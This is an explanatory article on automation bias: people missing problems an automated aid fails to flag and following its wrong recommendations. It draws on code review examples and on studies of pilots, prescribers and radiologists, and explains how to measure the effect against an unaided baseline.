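# Automation bias in review tasks: missed problems, wrong recommendations followed, and the effect of complexity

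## What are omission and commission errors in a review task?

Automation bias is relying on an automated aid's output instead of searching and checking for oneself. An automated aid here is any system that inspects an item and reports problems or recommends a decision to a person, who then decides. The bias shows up as two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person fails to act on a real problem that the aid did not report. In a commission error, the person acts on a recommendation or an alert that is wrong. Most of the research on these errors comes from aviation and process control, with less from medicine, but they can occur wherever people review work with an automated aid.

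Code review is one such task. A programmer submits a set of changes, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it, comments on it and decides whether to accept it into the shared program. Automated tools usually inspect the same changes. These include test suites, scanners that look for known fault patterns and, more recently, language models that write comments much as a human reviewer would.

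Suppose a pull request changes how an online shop computes refunds. One new line divides by the number of items in the order, so the program will crash if the customer has cancelled them all. The automated check reports no problems, and the reviewer makes an omission error by skimming the change and approving it because the report is clean. Now suppose the division is safe, but the check warns that a variable may be empty when the program reads it, even though a condition three lines earlier rules that out. The reviewer makes a commission error by accepting the warning without verifying it and sending the change back for an unnecessary fix.

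This example has eight possible outcomes, depending on whether there is a defect, whether the aid flags one, and what the reviewer does.

| State of the code | Aid's output | Reviewer asks for a correction | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Flag | Correct response to a correct flag | Miss despite a correct flag |
| Defect | Silence | Independent catch | **Omission error** |
| No defect | Flag | **Commission error** | Correct override of a false flag |
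| No defect | Silence | Needless objection of the reviewer's own | Correct approval |

In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, a study of drivers watching road scenes, the warning aid can fail through a miss, which is a hazard without a cue, or a false alarm, which is a cue without a hazard. An omission error therefore happens when the aid misses a problem and the person misses it too, and a commission error happens when the person accepts a false alarm.

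Each row of the table describes one possible problem, and a single pull request may contain many. An aid can comment on line 40 but not on line 112. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which, whenever the simulated system was wrong, it both failed to flag a dangerous medicine and raised a false alert about a safe one in the same patient's list. Participants therefore saw one medicine without an alert next to another with one, which is a different experience from reading a clean report, where the aid has flagged nothing.

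Two kinds of output fit the table less neatly. First, an aid may find a real defect but propose the wrong repair. A reviewer who accepts the repair makes a commission error, because the recommendation was wrong even though the flag was right. Second, an aid may say explicitly that a change is safe to merge. If a defect gets through as a result, the reviewer has still made an omission error, because they failed to act on a problem that the aid did not report. *Automation Bias*, an essay on the programmer Addy Osmani's website, describes a closely related problem that he calls rubber-stamping: a reviewer glances at code that an AI agent wrote, assumes it is probably right and merges it. In that case, the automated output is the code under review, and there is no separate report about it.

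### Automation bias, complacency, reliance and compliance

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, whose research with pilots and students established the subject, define automation bias as a tendency to treat an aid's output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb, here roughly "if the aid flagged nothing, nothing is wrong". *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes a fuller definition from Mosier and colleagues, which includes omission and commission errors as the results of this tendency.

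Other writers define automation bias more loosely. *Automation bias*, a systematic review focused on healthcare by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), defines it as the tendency to over-rely on automation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy report by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, uses nearly the same wording. This looser definition is easier to apply to accidents, where nobody recorded what the operator looked at, but it leaves open how much reliance is too much. Mosier and Skitka's definition at least specifies that the person's own search is missing.

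Complacency is monitoring an aid less closely than its reliability warrants, and it need not lead to an error. A reviewer who no longer opens the log of an unreliable test suite is complacent even in a month when the suite happens to catch everything. People can also be complacent about an aid whose reliability they underestimate. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a simulated flight task in which participants guessed on average that their aid announced about 81% of events. It announced 94%, and they still missed events it did not announce.

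People can also make errors after looking at all the relevant information. Lyell and colleagues point to earlier studies in which some people inspected everything that would have exposed a wrong recommendation and still followed it, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treat bias and complacency as overlapping phenomena with attention at the centre of both. This account would cover a person who looks at the right gauge while thinking about something else. Although the two overlap, they need different evidence. To establish complacency, a researcher has to record what people look at and compare it with the checking that the aid's reliability calls for, whereas automation bias shows in people's decisions.

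Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished two responses to a warning system, reliance and compliance. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, define both by behaviour alone. Reliance is accepting the absence of an alarm as a true sign that all is well, and compliance is taking the action that an alarm or recommendation specifies. Neither is a mistake in itself. For example, a reviewer who approves sound code after a clean report has correctly relied on the aid. Over-reliance, where the person stops monitoring because no alarm sounds, can lead to omission errors. Over-compliance, where the person accepts every suggestion without confirming it, can lead to commission errors.

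Reliance and compliance can change separately, which is the main reason to distinguish them. According to the studies that Drnec and colleagues review, people who see an aid miss problems start to monitor more and so rely on it less, while false alarms reduce compliance. Users of a code scanner that raises twenty false warnings a day may therefore start to dismiss its warnings while still assuming that code is fine when it raises none. It is less certain how much false alarms reduce compliance. In the road-scene experiments, participants ignored the cues at both high and low reliability when the errors included false alarms, and some earlier simulator studies had found similar compliance at quite different false-alarm rates.

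### Why a raw error rate does not show bias

People miss defects without any aid. They also object to sound work without any prompting. If 55% of reviewers overlook a fault after a clean report, that figure alone cannot show how many of them would have overlooked it anyway. The missing quantity is the error rate in an unaided control, meaning the same task done without the aid. Subtracting it gives the excess error rate, in percentage points:

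Excess omission rate = P(no action | problem, aid silent) − P(no action | problem, no aid)

Excess commission rate = P(action | no problem, aid flags) − P(action | no problem, no aid)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each line compares two groups of decisions about the same material. The groups differ only in whether the reviewer had an aid that gave wrong output.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the subtraction. Suppose 100 programmers review a code change without an aid. The change contains one defect that the experimenters planted (a seeded defect) and one passage that looks odd but is correct. Without the aid, 40 programmers miss the defect and 5 request a needless repair to the correct passage. Another 100 review the same change with an aid that misses the defect and flags the correct passage. Of these, 55 miss the defect and 35 request the needless repair. Omission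 errors are therefore more common than commission errors among programmers with the aid, at 55% against 35%. But subtracting the rates without the aid gives an increase of 55 − 40 = 15 percentage points for omission and 35 − 5 = 30 for commission, so the aid's wrong flag added twice as many errors as its failure to flag the defect.

The same reversal occurs in real data. Lyell and colleagues asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine hypothetical patients each, with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none. Without alerts, participants missed the dangerous medicine in 49.1% of scenarios; when the system wrongly stayed silent about it, they missed it in 77.8%. They withheld the safe medicine in 7.4% of scenarios without alerts and in 64.3% when a false alert named it. The raw rates put omission ahead. The excess rates are 28.7 points for omission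 and 56.9 for commission. (Lyell and colleagues print such differences with a percent sign, but they are percentage points. In relative terms, omission errors rose by a little under three fifths.)

Earlier work has also expressed the effect as a comparison of probabilities. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* adopts a rule from research on clinical reminders: a warning system produces compliance if a necessary action is more likely with the system than without it, and reactance if the action is less likely. This comparison includes both cases where the system is right and cases where it is wrong, whereas the excess error rate includes only cases where it is wrong.

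Baseline performance without the aid has to be measured on the same problems. The faults an aid misses may be obscure ones that people also miss, so a control group tested on easier faults would make the aid look more harmful than it is. To avoid this, Skitka gave two groups of students identical simulated flights of 100 events, one group with an automated monitor and one without, and compared them on the six events that the monitor failed to announce. Lyell and colleagues had every participant work under all the conditions and randomly assigned the patient scenarios to conditions.

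Commission errors are harder to compare with an unaided baseline. Skitka reported no such baseline, reasoning that a person can follow a wrong directive only if an aid issues one. That holds if a commission error means obeying the aid. But if it means taking the wrong action, such as withholding a safe medicine, people can make the error unaided, and in the prescribing experiment they did so at a rate of 7.4%. The unaided rate in the flight task would presumably be close to zero, since participants without the monitor have little reason to press a reset button while every gauge reads normal. The baseline matters more in code review, because reviewers do object to correct code unprompted.

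Error counts also depend on the scoring rules. Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event, even a wrong one, as a sign that the participant had noticed it. Lyell and colleagues counted a prescribing error as caught if the participant repaired it, for instance by lowering a harmful dose. They also used "omission error" for overriding a correct alert, which happened in 8.3% of scenarios and which the table above places in a different cell. An experimenter studying code review must likewise decide whether a reviewer who comments on the right line but misdescribes the fault has caught it.

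In their systematic review *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found that few studies reported whether automation bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

Reviewers can reason well and still have a positive excess error rate. A reviewer with fifty pull requests to read and an aid that errs once in a thousand may sensibly check less, and will then let through some defects that an unaided colleague would have caught. This explanation applies less to Skitka's experiment, because her participants knew that the gauges and map were always accurate and that the monitor was not. The rational response to a conflict was therefore to disregard the monitor.

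The rate also doesn't show whether an aid is worth having. In the invented example, suppose that reviewers miss only 10% of the defects that the aid correctly flags, and that the aid flags 80% of all defects. Reviewers with the aid then miss 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 55% = 19% of defects, against 40% without it. With these miss rates, the aid reduces missed defects despite the bias as long as it flags more than a third of all defects. This calculation ignores false alarms and assumes that the defects the aid finds are as hard for people as the ones it misses. Skitka's students showed the same pattern. Those with the monitor responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it, but they did worse on the six unannounced events.

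### Task complexity and verification complexity

Task complexity is how much information a task requires a person to combine, with or without an aid. Lyell and colleagues varied it by changing the number of facts in each patient scenario, such as conditions, symptoms, test results, allergies and requested prescriptions. Simple scenarios had six facts and three medicines to prescribe, while complex ones had seventeen facts and eight medicines. Any fact might interact with any other, so the number of pairs to consider grows faster than the number of facts, from 15 pairs with six facts to 136 with seventeen.

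Verification is checking an aid's output against evidence that does not depend on the aid. Verification complexity is how much information and reasoning that check takes, and it is separate from task complexity. Lyell and Coiera centred their review on verification complexity and rated it for the tasks in earlier experiments.

A hard problem can have an answer that is easy to check. A programmer may need days of reading to find the one input that crashes a large program. If an aid reports that the program crashes on an empty file, the programmer can test that within seconds.

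It is less common for verification to be harder than the task. When the aid's output answers the same question as the task, the person can check it by doing the task again, which takes little more effort than the task itself. Verification becomes harder only when the output includes a claim that the task would not otherwise have raised. Consider a pull request that changes only the version number of a third-party library. The reviewer normally needs just the new number, the release notes and the test results. Then a scanner reports that the new version contains a security hole through which an attacker could reach the company's program. To check this, the reviewer must trace which parts of the library the program calls, and with what data, through thousands of lines of code that nobody on the team wrote.

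A flag also gives the reviewer a specific place to start checking. In the prescribing experiment, the alert linked directly to the reference entry for the medicine in question, so a participant could start from the same place whether the scenario had three medicines or eight. To confirm a clean report, in which nothing is flagged, the reviewer has to search every medicine, or every line of the pull request, for a problem that may not exist. Verification complexity therefore rises with task complexity for a clean report, but may hardly change for a specific flag.

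## How often do people miss a problem that an automated check did not report?

In the main experiments comparing people with and without an aid, those with it missed roughly 40% to 80% of the problems it failed to report. The increase in the miss rate caused by the aid varied far more, from about 5 percentage points among experienced readers of breast X-rays to 38 points among students in a simulated cockpit.

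### Students in a simulated cockpit

The 38 points come from an experiment with 80 undergraduates in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which Skitka describes more fully in her report to NASA. Each student sat alone at a screen divided into four. In one quarter, the student used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol lined up with a moving circle. This task was continuous and took most of the student's attention. Another quarter held a map, and the student had to press a red or blue button whenever the aircraft passed a marker of that colour. A third held four gauges. The student had to press a gauge's button if it went into its red zone, or a reset button if three did so together. The last quarter was reserved for the aid, which announced these events and recommended the response. Only half the students had the aid.

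The session consisted of eight flights, each lasting 8 minutes 20 seconds, with 100 events in all. The aid announced nothing for six of the events, and for another six it recommended an action that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that their other instruments could not, but according to the trade publication Aviation Today, they also heard it described as highly reliable.

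Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. (Skitka's text gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but the mean she reports implies 59%.) The aided students made commission errors even more often, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations (65%). Only one of them followed none, and nearly half followed five or six. The unaided group's totals imply that it got practically all of those six events right.

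In the study by Skitka and colleagues, students with an automated aid were more accurate overall than students without one. On the 88 events where the aid was right, the aided students responded correctly 94% of the time and the unaided students 82%. The statement in the paper's abstract that unaided participants outperformed aided ones is true only of the 12 events where the aid was wrong. The aid raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 52 when it was wrong. At those rates, it would reduce overall accuracy if it were wrong on more than about a fifth of events, although students who met that many failures would probably rely on it less.

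The unaided group missed 3% of the unannounced events, but the same students made errors on 18% of ordinary events. Much of the gap may come from Skitka's scoring, which accepted any response to an unannounced event but required the right response to an ordinary one, so the 3% counts only failures to respond at all.

Both groups saw identical events on identical instruments, so neither the difficulty of the events nor general boredom can explain the difference between 41% and 3%. How the aided students used the attention they saved is less clear. They tracked the circle no better than the unaided students, and they rated the task as equally difficult and reported equal effort. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more events (a correlation of 0.44), but they answered that question after the session, so the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

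The size of the effect also varies. In a second experiment by Skitka, with the same task but no unaided group, 144 students working alone or in pairs missed 31% of the unannounced events, and about half the participants missed none.

The students took part for course credit, and ignoring a red gauge had no consequences, as it returned to a safe value after ten seconds. Indifference alone doesn't explain the result, because the stakes were equally low for the unaided students, who still reacted to nearly everything. Low stakes could still have made the effect larger, since people with little to lose have more reason to take a shortcut when an aid makes one available. The students' inexperience is a weaker objection. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency among experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. They also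 tied complacency to doing several tasks at once, as the students did with the joystick. In this respect code reviewers are more like radiologists than pilots, because they usually have only one pull request open.

### Cancers that the software did not mark

In breast screening, a trained reader examines mammograms (breast X-rays) and decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. Computer-aided detection software marks areas that might be cancerous. These marks, or prompts, are only meant to draw the reader's attention, and the reader decides what each area is. In a British trial by Taylor and colleagues, 50 readers examined the films of 180 patients, 60 of whom had cancer, once with the software and once without. On average, the software made no significant difference to how many cancers they caught.

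Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues at City University in London suspected that this average hid effects in opposite directions. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), they set out to estimate how often readers fail when the software fails. The trial contained too few such failures, so they assembled a new set of 60 patients from the manufacturer's archive. Thirty had cancer, and of these the software had placed no prompts on nine and prompted only the wrong places on another 11. The researchers kept the number of patients and the number of correct prompts close to those in the trial so that readers would not notice how much worse the software was doing.

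Twenty readers from the trial examined this set with the prompts and caught only 52% of the cancers. Because the films themselves might have been hard to read, the researchers then had 19 other readers examine them without prompts.

| Software's output on the cancer case | Missed with prompts | Missed without prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt anywhere | 79% | 54% | 25 points |
| Prompts in the wrong place only | 47% | 34% | 13 points |
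| Prompt on the cancer | 19% | 10% | 9 points (not significant) |

The first row is the closest match to a code review in which the automated check reports no problems. Its 25-point difference is not far from the one in the prescribing experiment with medical students.

Readers were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in more than whether they saw prompts. Twelve of the 20 readers with prompts were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. If radiologists are better readers, this should have helped the prompted group, but that group did worse. A more serious concern is that the prompted group also missed more of the cancers that the software had marked correctly (last row of the table) and recalled fewer healthy patients (10% against 14%). These readers may just have been more reluctant to recall anyone. Subtracting the 9-point difference in the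 last row as a rough correction for that reluctance leaves 16 points for unmarked cancers and 4 for misplaced prompts. This may subtract too much, since the software itself could have caused the reluctance.

Some of the cancers were probably impossible to see. Six senior readers were shown where each cancer was and identified films on which they could still hardly find it. Alberdi and colleagues therefore excluded six cancers. Of the remaining unmarked cancers, readers with prompts missed 67% and readers without prompts missed 46%, so the exclusion narrowed the gap only to 21 percentage points.

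Every reader with prompts missed two of the cancers, while six unaided readers recalled one and four recalled the other. The senior readers judged both cancers invisible, so those unaided readers probably recalled the right patient for the wrong reason. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, went back to the paper forms from Taylor's trial to check which areas readers had marked on 45 of the less obvious cancer cases. In about 13.5% of the recalls, the reader had not picked out the cancer. Similarly, a code reviewer might send back a faulty change because of a harmless line.

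The same forms allow a better comparison, because each reader in the trial had seen each film both with and without prompts. With the software, readers were 4.7 percentage points less likely to mark a cancerous area that it had failed to prompt correctly, and 1.6 points more likely to mark one that it had prompted. The 4.7-point drop is much smaller than 25 points, possibly because the readers served as their own controls, the films were not selected for software failures, and a cancer often appears in more than one view, so an unprompted area could belong to a cancer prompted elsewhere. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to the average effect when the software works at its ordinary accuracy.

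The handbook chapter *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes a study by Taplin and colleagues in which 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice, once with detection software and once without. With the software, the radiologists caught more of the visible cancers that it marked and fewer of those that it did not.

### The best readers and the hardest cancers

Averages over readers hide how the software's effect varied with the reader's skill and the difficulty of the cancer. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, measured the skill of each reader in Taylor's trial without the software, as the share of cancer patients recalled minus the share of healthy patients recalled. They measured each cancer's difficulty as the proportion of unaided readers who missed it. The software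 raised the 44 weaker readers' detection of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered the six strongest readers' detection of the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7).

The software could help little with those hard cancers, because it tended to miss the ones that readers also missed. It correctly prompted 37 of the 45 easy cancers but only 4 of the 15 hard ones. The strongest readers had the most room to get worse on the hard cancers, because they caught 40% of them without the software, compared with 29% for the other readers.

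The loss of 14.5 points is about 13 decisions out of some 90. Povyakalo and colleagues separated strong readers from weak ones, and easy cancers from hard ones, after seeing the results, and they call the analysis exploratory. The readers who did best without the software may also have been partly lucky, in which case they would have done worse on any second reading. Povyakalo and colleagues consider this unlikely, since a reader's grade had no significant correlation with the share of cancers caught. The 2008 analysis addresses the problem more directly by grading readers on both readings together. Alberdi and colleagues still found that the most effective 10% to 20% did worse with the software on moderately difficult areas. The software had prompted those areas correctly, so missing prompts can't explain the loss. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that good readers may find prompts distracting.

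### Explanations other than too much trust

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) argue in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* that people can make the same errors even when they distrust the software, as some of the mammogram readers said they did. If so, the errors alone do not show that these readers trusted it too much. The paper describes several ways people can miss a problem.

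One explanation is that readers spent less time searching films that had no prompts. The software produced many false prompts, about two per patient in one evaluation, so a film with none stood out, and readers learned that such films were usually normal. Checking false prompts also takes time and concentration, which leaves less for the rest of the film. This effect doesn't depend on trust in the software, and it can occur even in cases where the software is right.

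Readers may also use the prompts to decide cases they are unsure about. For example, a reader might notice a faint shadow but dismiss it because the software has not marked it. The manufacturer's label warned against this, and the trial's instructions told readers to look at the films before the prompts. Yet Hartswood and colleagues observed readers who took a missing prompt as a reason not to recall the patient, according to the handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues.

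Readers may also change their standard of evidence before they see any prompt. A reader working alone might recall a borderline patient to be safe. A reader who expects prompts may provisionally decide not to recall the same patient, and keep to that decision if the software marks nothing. This would be hard to detect or forbid, because the reader has never overruled a finding and so has broken no rule. Readers also know that a screening programme can handle only so many recalls. If prompts lead them to recall more patients, they may compensate by requiring stronger evidence before recalling anyone else.

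The trial gives some support to the idea that readers settle doubts this way. When Alberdi and colleagues compared each reader's two decisions on the same film, readers who had been unsure about a healthy patient without the software tended to move towards "no recall" with it. They found no such shift for patients with cancer. A stricter standard would also fit the 9-point loss on correctly marked cancers in their own experiment, since the prompt had already shown readers where to look. But we can't tell from marks on a form whether a reader overlooked a shadow or saw it and dismissed it, so how much each contributed remains unknown.

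### When is the absence of a flag good evidence?

How strongly a clean report suggests that nothing is wrong depends on three quantities: the share of items that have a problem (*p*), the aid's detection rate (*d*), and the share of sound items that it leaves unflagged (*q*). Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an unflagged item has a problem:

P(problem | no flag) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*q*]

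Suppose that one pull request in ten contains a serious defect and that the aid leaves 80% of sound ones unflagged.

| Aid's detection rate | Chance of a defect after a clean report |
|---|---|
| No aid | 10% |
| 50% | 6.5% |
| 75% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.4% |
| 99% | 0.14% |

Whether to search after a clean report depends on how long the search takes and how much time it is likely to save. Suppose a thorough search takes an hour and finds half of the remaining defects, and each missed defect causes 50 hours of later work. Searching then saves time on average if the chance of a remaining defect is above 4%, because 4% × ½ × 50 hours equals the one hour spent searching. On these invented figures, searching is still worthwhile after a clean report from an aid that detects half of all defects, but a reviewer can reasonably skip it if the aid detects three quarters.

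The mammogram readers had much less reason to be reassured by an absence of prompts. Each set of 60 patients in Taylor's trial included one or two cancer cases without any prompt and between six and 11 healthy ones, so between 8% and 25% of the unmarked cases had cancer. In Alberdi and colleagues' set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases had cancer, or 33%. The absence of prompts lowered the chance of cancer in that set from one in two to one in three, which is still far too high to send a patient home.

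The calculation also assumes that the aid is equally likely to detect every problem, which is far from true for hard problems. Suppose a reader thinks a faint shadow is 50% likely to be cancer, and the software leaves 95% of harmless shadows unmarked. If the software detects 37 in 45 cancers, as it did for the easy ones in the trial, a missing prompt should lower the reader's estimate to 16%. If it detects only 4 in 15, as it did for the hard ones, the estimate should fall only to 44%. A reader who applies the software's overall detection rate to a hard case will therefore be far too reassured. This would explain the losses among strong readers on hard cancers, because they are the ones who notice faint shadows.

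These studies used old software, which the US regulator approved in 1998. A clean result from a current system that detects more cancers and raises fewer false alarms would be stronger evidence, so relying on it would be more reasonable. It would then matter whether a careful reader would have caught the cancers the system still misses. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and judged that research on automation bias in workplaces with modern AI remains limited, so the older mammography results are a better guide to how automation bias works than to how often it occurs today.

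### Rare problems

People miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare, which psychologists who study visual search call the prevalence effect. Someone looking for a target that appears in one image in a hundred misses it more often than someone looking for the same target in every second image. Searchers who seldom find anything give up sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a find. Alberdi and colleagues cite work by Egglin and colleagues in which radiologists' judgements about lung disease shifted with how common the disease was among the cases they read.

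Half the patients in the set that Alberdi and colleagues assembled had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening, so the miss rates may not apply in a clinic. The high share of cancer cases cannot explain the difference between the two groups, because both read the same films.

An aid also makes problems rarer among the items it leaves unflagged. In the pull request example, one change in ten has a serious defect, but among changes that a 90% aid leaves unflagged, only about one in 73 does. Even a reviewer who conscientiously searches every unflagged change will probably search less well because defects are so rare. An experiment that plants a defect in every second change would not capture this effect.

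Experience does not necessarily correct this. Reviewers can identify a false alarm by checking it, but when both they and the aid miss a defect, they have no sign of it until something breaks. The readers who saw the set with 20 badly prompted cancers show how little people may notice. Ten of them returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, although it had missed about twice as many. Five thought its prompts had been more useful this time because fewer of them were distracting.

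## How often do people follow an incorrect automated recommendation?

Published rates range from about 5% of decisions among clinicians writing prescriptions to nearly 100% among pilots in a simulator. Much of that range arises because the high figures are shares of the occasions when the aid was wrong, while the lowest are shares of all decisions, including those where it was right. Some studies also measured how often people make the same error without the aid. In those studies, the increase in errors with wrong advice ranged from zero among very experienced readers of brain scans to 57 percentage points among medical students in a prescribing experiment.

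### Pilots who shut down a working engine

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had professional pilots fly a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, in which the automation sometimes failed. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine after the crew-alerting system falsely reported that it was on fire, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire.

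On a questionnaire after the flight, the pilots indicated that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to keep the engine running. Their answers are evidence against the idea that they were only being careful, shutting down the engine because an unnecessary shutdown seemed less serious than ignoring a real fire.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to remember expected cues that had never appeared. A pilot with such a memory would sincerely report having confirmed the fire, so interviews can't show whether these pilots failed to look at the other indicators or looked and saw what they expected.

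*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two failings: weak automation bias, in which people follow an aid without consulting evidence that contradicts it, and strong automation bias, in which they know of the evidence and follow the aid anyway. A hospital case in Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP's Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) fits the strong form. A pharmacy worker typed "DIL" to order Dilantin, a seizure drug, but after an interruption ordered the heart drug diltiazem by mistake. A nurse later noticed that the dispensing cabinet's display disagreed with the patient's medication record, but took the display to be right and gave the diltiazem. The patient's blood pressure and heart rate fell dangerously.

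The engine-fire experiment had no unaided control, but the baseline error rate was probably close to zero. The baseline was much higher in an earlier simulation by Mosier and colleagues (1992). According to Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist in that simulation wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% did so. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error. The automated checklist therefore raised the error rate by 50 percentage points, and a third of the pilots who appeared to follow it might have shut down the wrong engine anyway.

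Students in Skitka's first experiment followed 65% of the aid's wrong directives. Those who estimated that the aid gave more wrong directives tended to follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). In the second experiment, students followed 54% of wrong directives, and working with a partner made no significant difference.

### Clinicians who changed a right answer

Goddard and colleagues (2014) asked clinicians to prescribe for 20 hypothetical patients, showed them simulated computer advice that was sometimes wrong, and then let them change the prescription. According to Patient Safety Solutions, clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2% of cases. The advice improved their decision in 13.1% of cases, about two and a half times as often.

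*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) used a similar measure with 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again with a real AI model's prediction on the screen. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made many errors on the rest. In each round, participants had only ten seconds per image for half the images.

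An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, participants moved their estimate across 25% to agree with the AI. They went from right to wrong 38 times (7%) and from wrong to right 29 times (5%). By this measure the AI caused slightly more errors than it corrected, although it reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

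Some of those 38 switches may not have been caused by the AI. Participants' unaided estimates were off by about 14 points on average, so a person who answered 20% the first time could easily answer 30% two weeks later without any advice. The experiment had no group that made both estimates unaided, so we can't tell how often that happens.

Time pressure did not change the number of harmful switches, which was 19 of 280 under each condition. With so few cases, a moderate effect could have escaped notice. The harmful switches did end further from the truth under the countdown, by 27.8 points on average compared with 19.4, but Rosbach and colleagues report this only as a description and did not test it. They did find a statistically significant increase in how far people moved towards the AI's number, using the measure

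reliance = |final − own| / (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

where "own" is the person's unaided estimate. Someone who first says 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. The average rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it. Ten seconds per image is also an artificial kind of pressure, since in a laboratory the pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting.

### Radiologists who saw a wrong rating

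Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found far higher error rates with mammograms. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. The researchers chose a suggested category to show with each mammogram, but the radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

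| Reader's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* points out that the first column of percentages shows the radiologists' accuracy with correct advice, not their unaided accuracy. The difference therefore combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If inexperienced readers would have rated 60% of the images correctly unaided (an invented figure), about 20 points of the 60-point difference would be help and 40 would be harm.

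In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, in 20 brain scans with and without AI. On the scans where the AI marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

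Each level had only three readers and 30 readings per condition, so one unusual reader could have produced much of the pattern. The measure is also sensitive, because a reader who moved one step up the scale from "unremarkable" counts as influenced even if she would not have reported an aneurysm.

### Electrocardiograms and language models

Computers often supply a diagnosis with an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* cites Tsai and colleagues (2003) as an example of clinicians accepting a system's guidance and no longer looking for confirming evidence. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the computer's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In 10% of cases, the error led to unnecessary treatment with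 drugs for heart rhythm and blood clotting.

Language models give advice in fluent prose instead of a label or a number. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using such a model showed significant automation bias in their diagnostic reasoning, even when the model was wrong. This appears to be a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which physicians received erroneous advice from a language model. Confident wording may plausibly make people accept more errors, but to compare language models with other kinds of aid, a study would have to present the same wrong advice in both forms. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this as a concern that the studies it identified had not tested directly.

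### Why the rates differ so widely

The table includes the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues for comparison.

| Study | Participants | Wrong output | What counts as an error | Comparison | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosier and colleagues, 1998 | Professional pilots | False engine-fire alert | Shutting down the engine | None | Virtually all |
| Mosier and colleagues, 1992 | Pilots | Automated checklist naming the wrong engine | Shutting down that engine | 25% with a traditional checklist | 75% |
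| Skitka | 40 students | Directive that the instruments contradict | Obeying it | None reported | 65% |
| Lyell and colleagues | 120 medical students | False alert about a safe medicine | Withholding it | 7.4% without alerts | 64.3% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Wrong mammogram category | Any wrong rating | 18–20% with correct suggestions | 80%, 75% and 55%, from least to most experienced |
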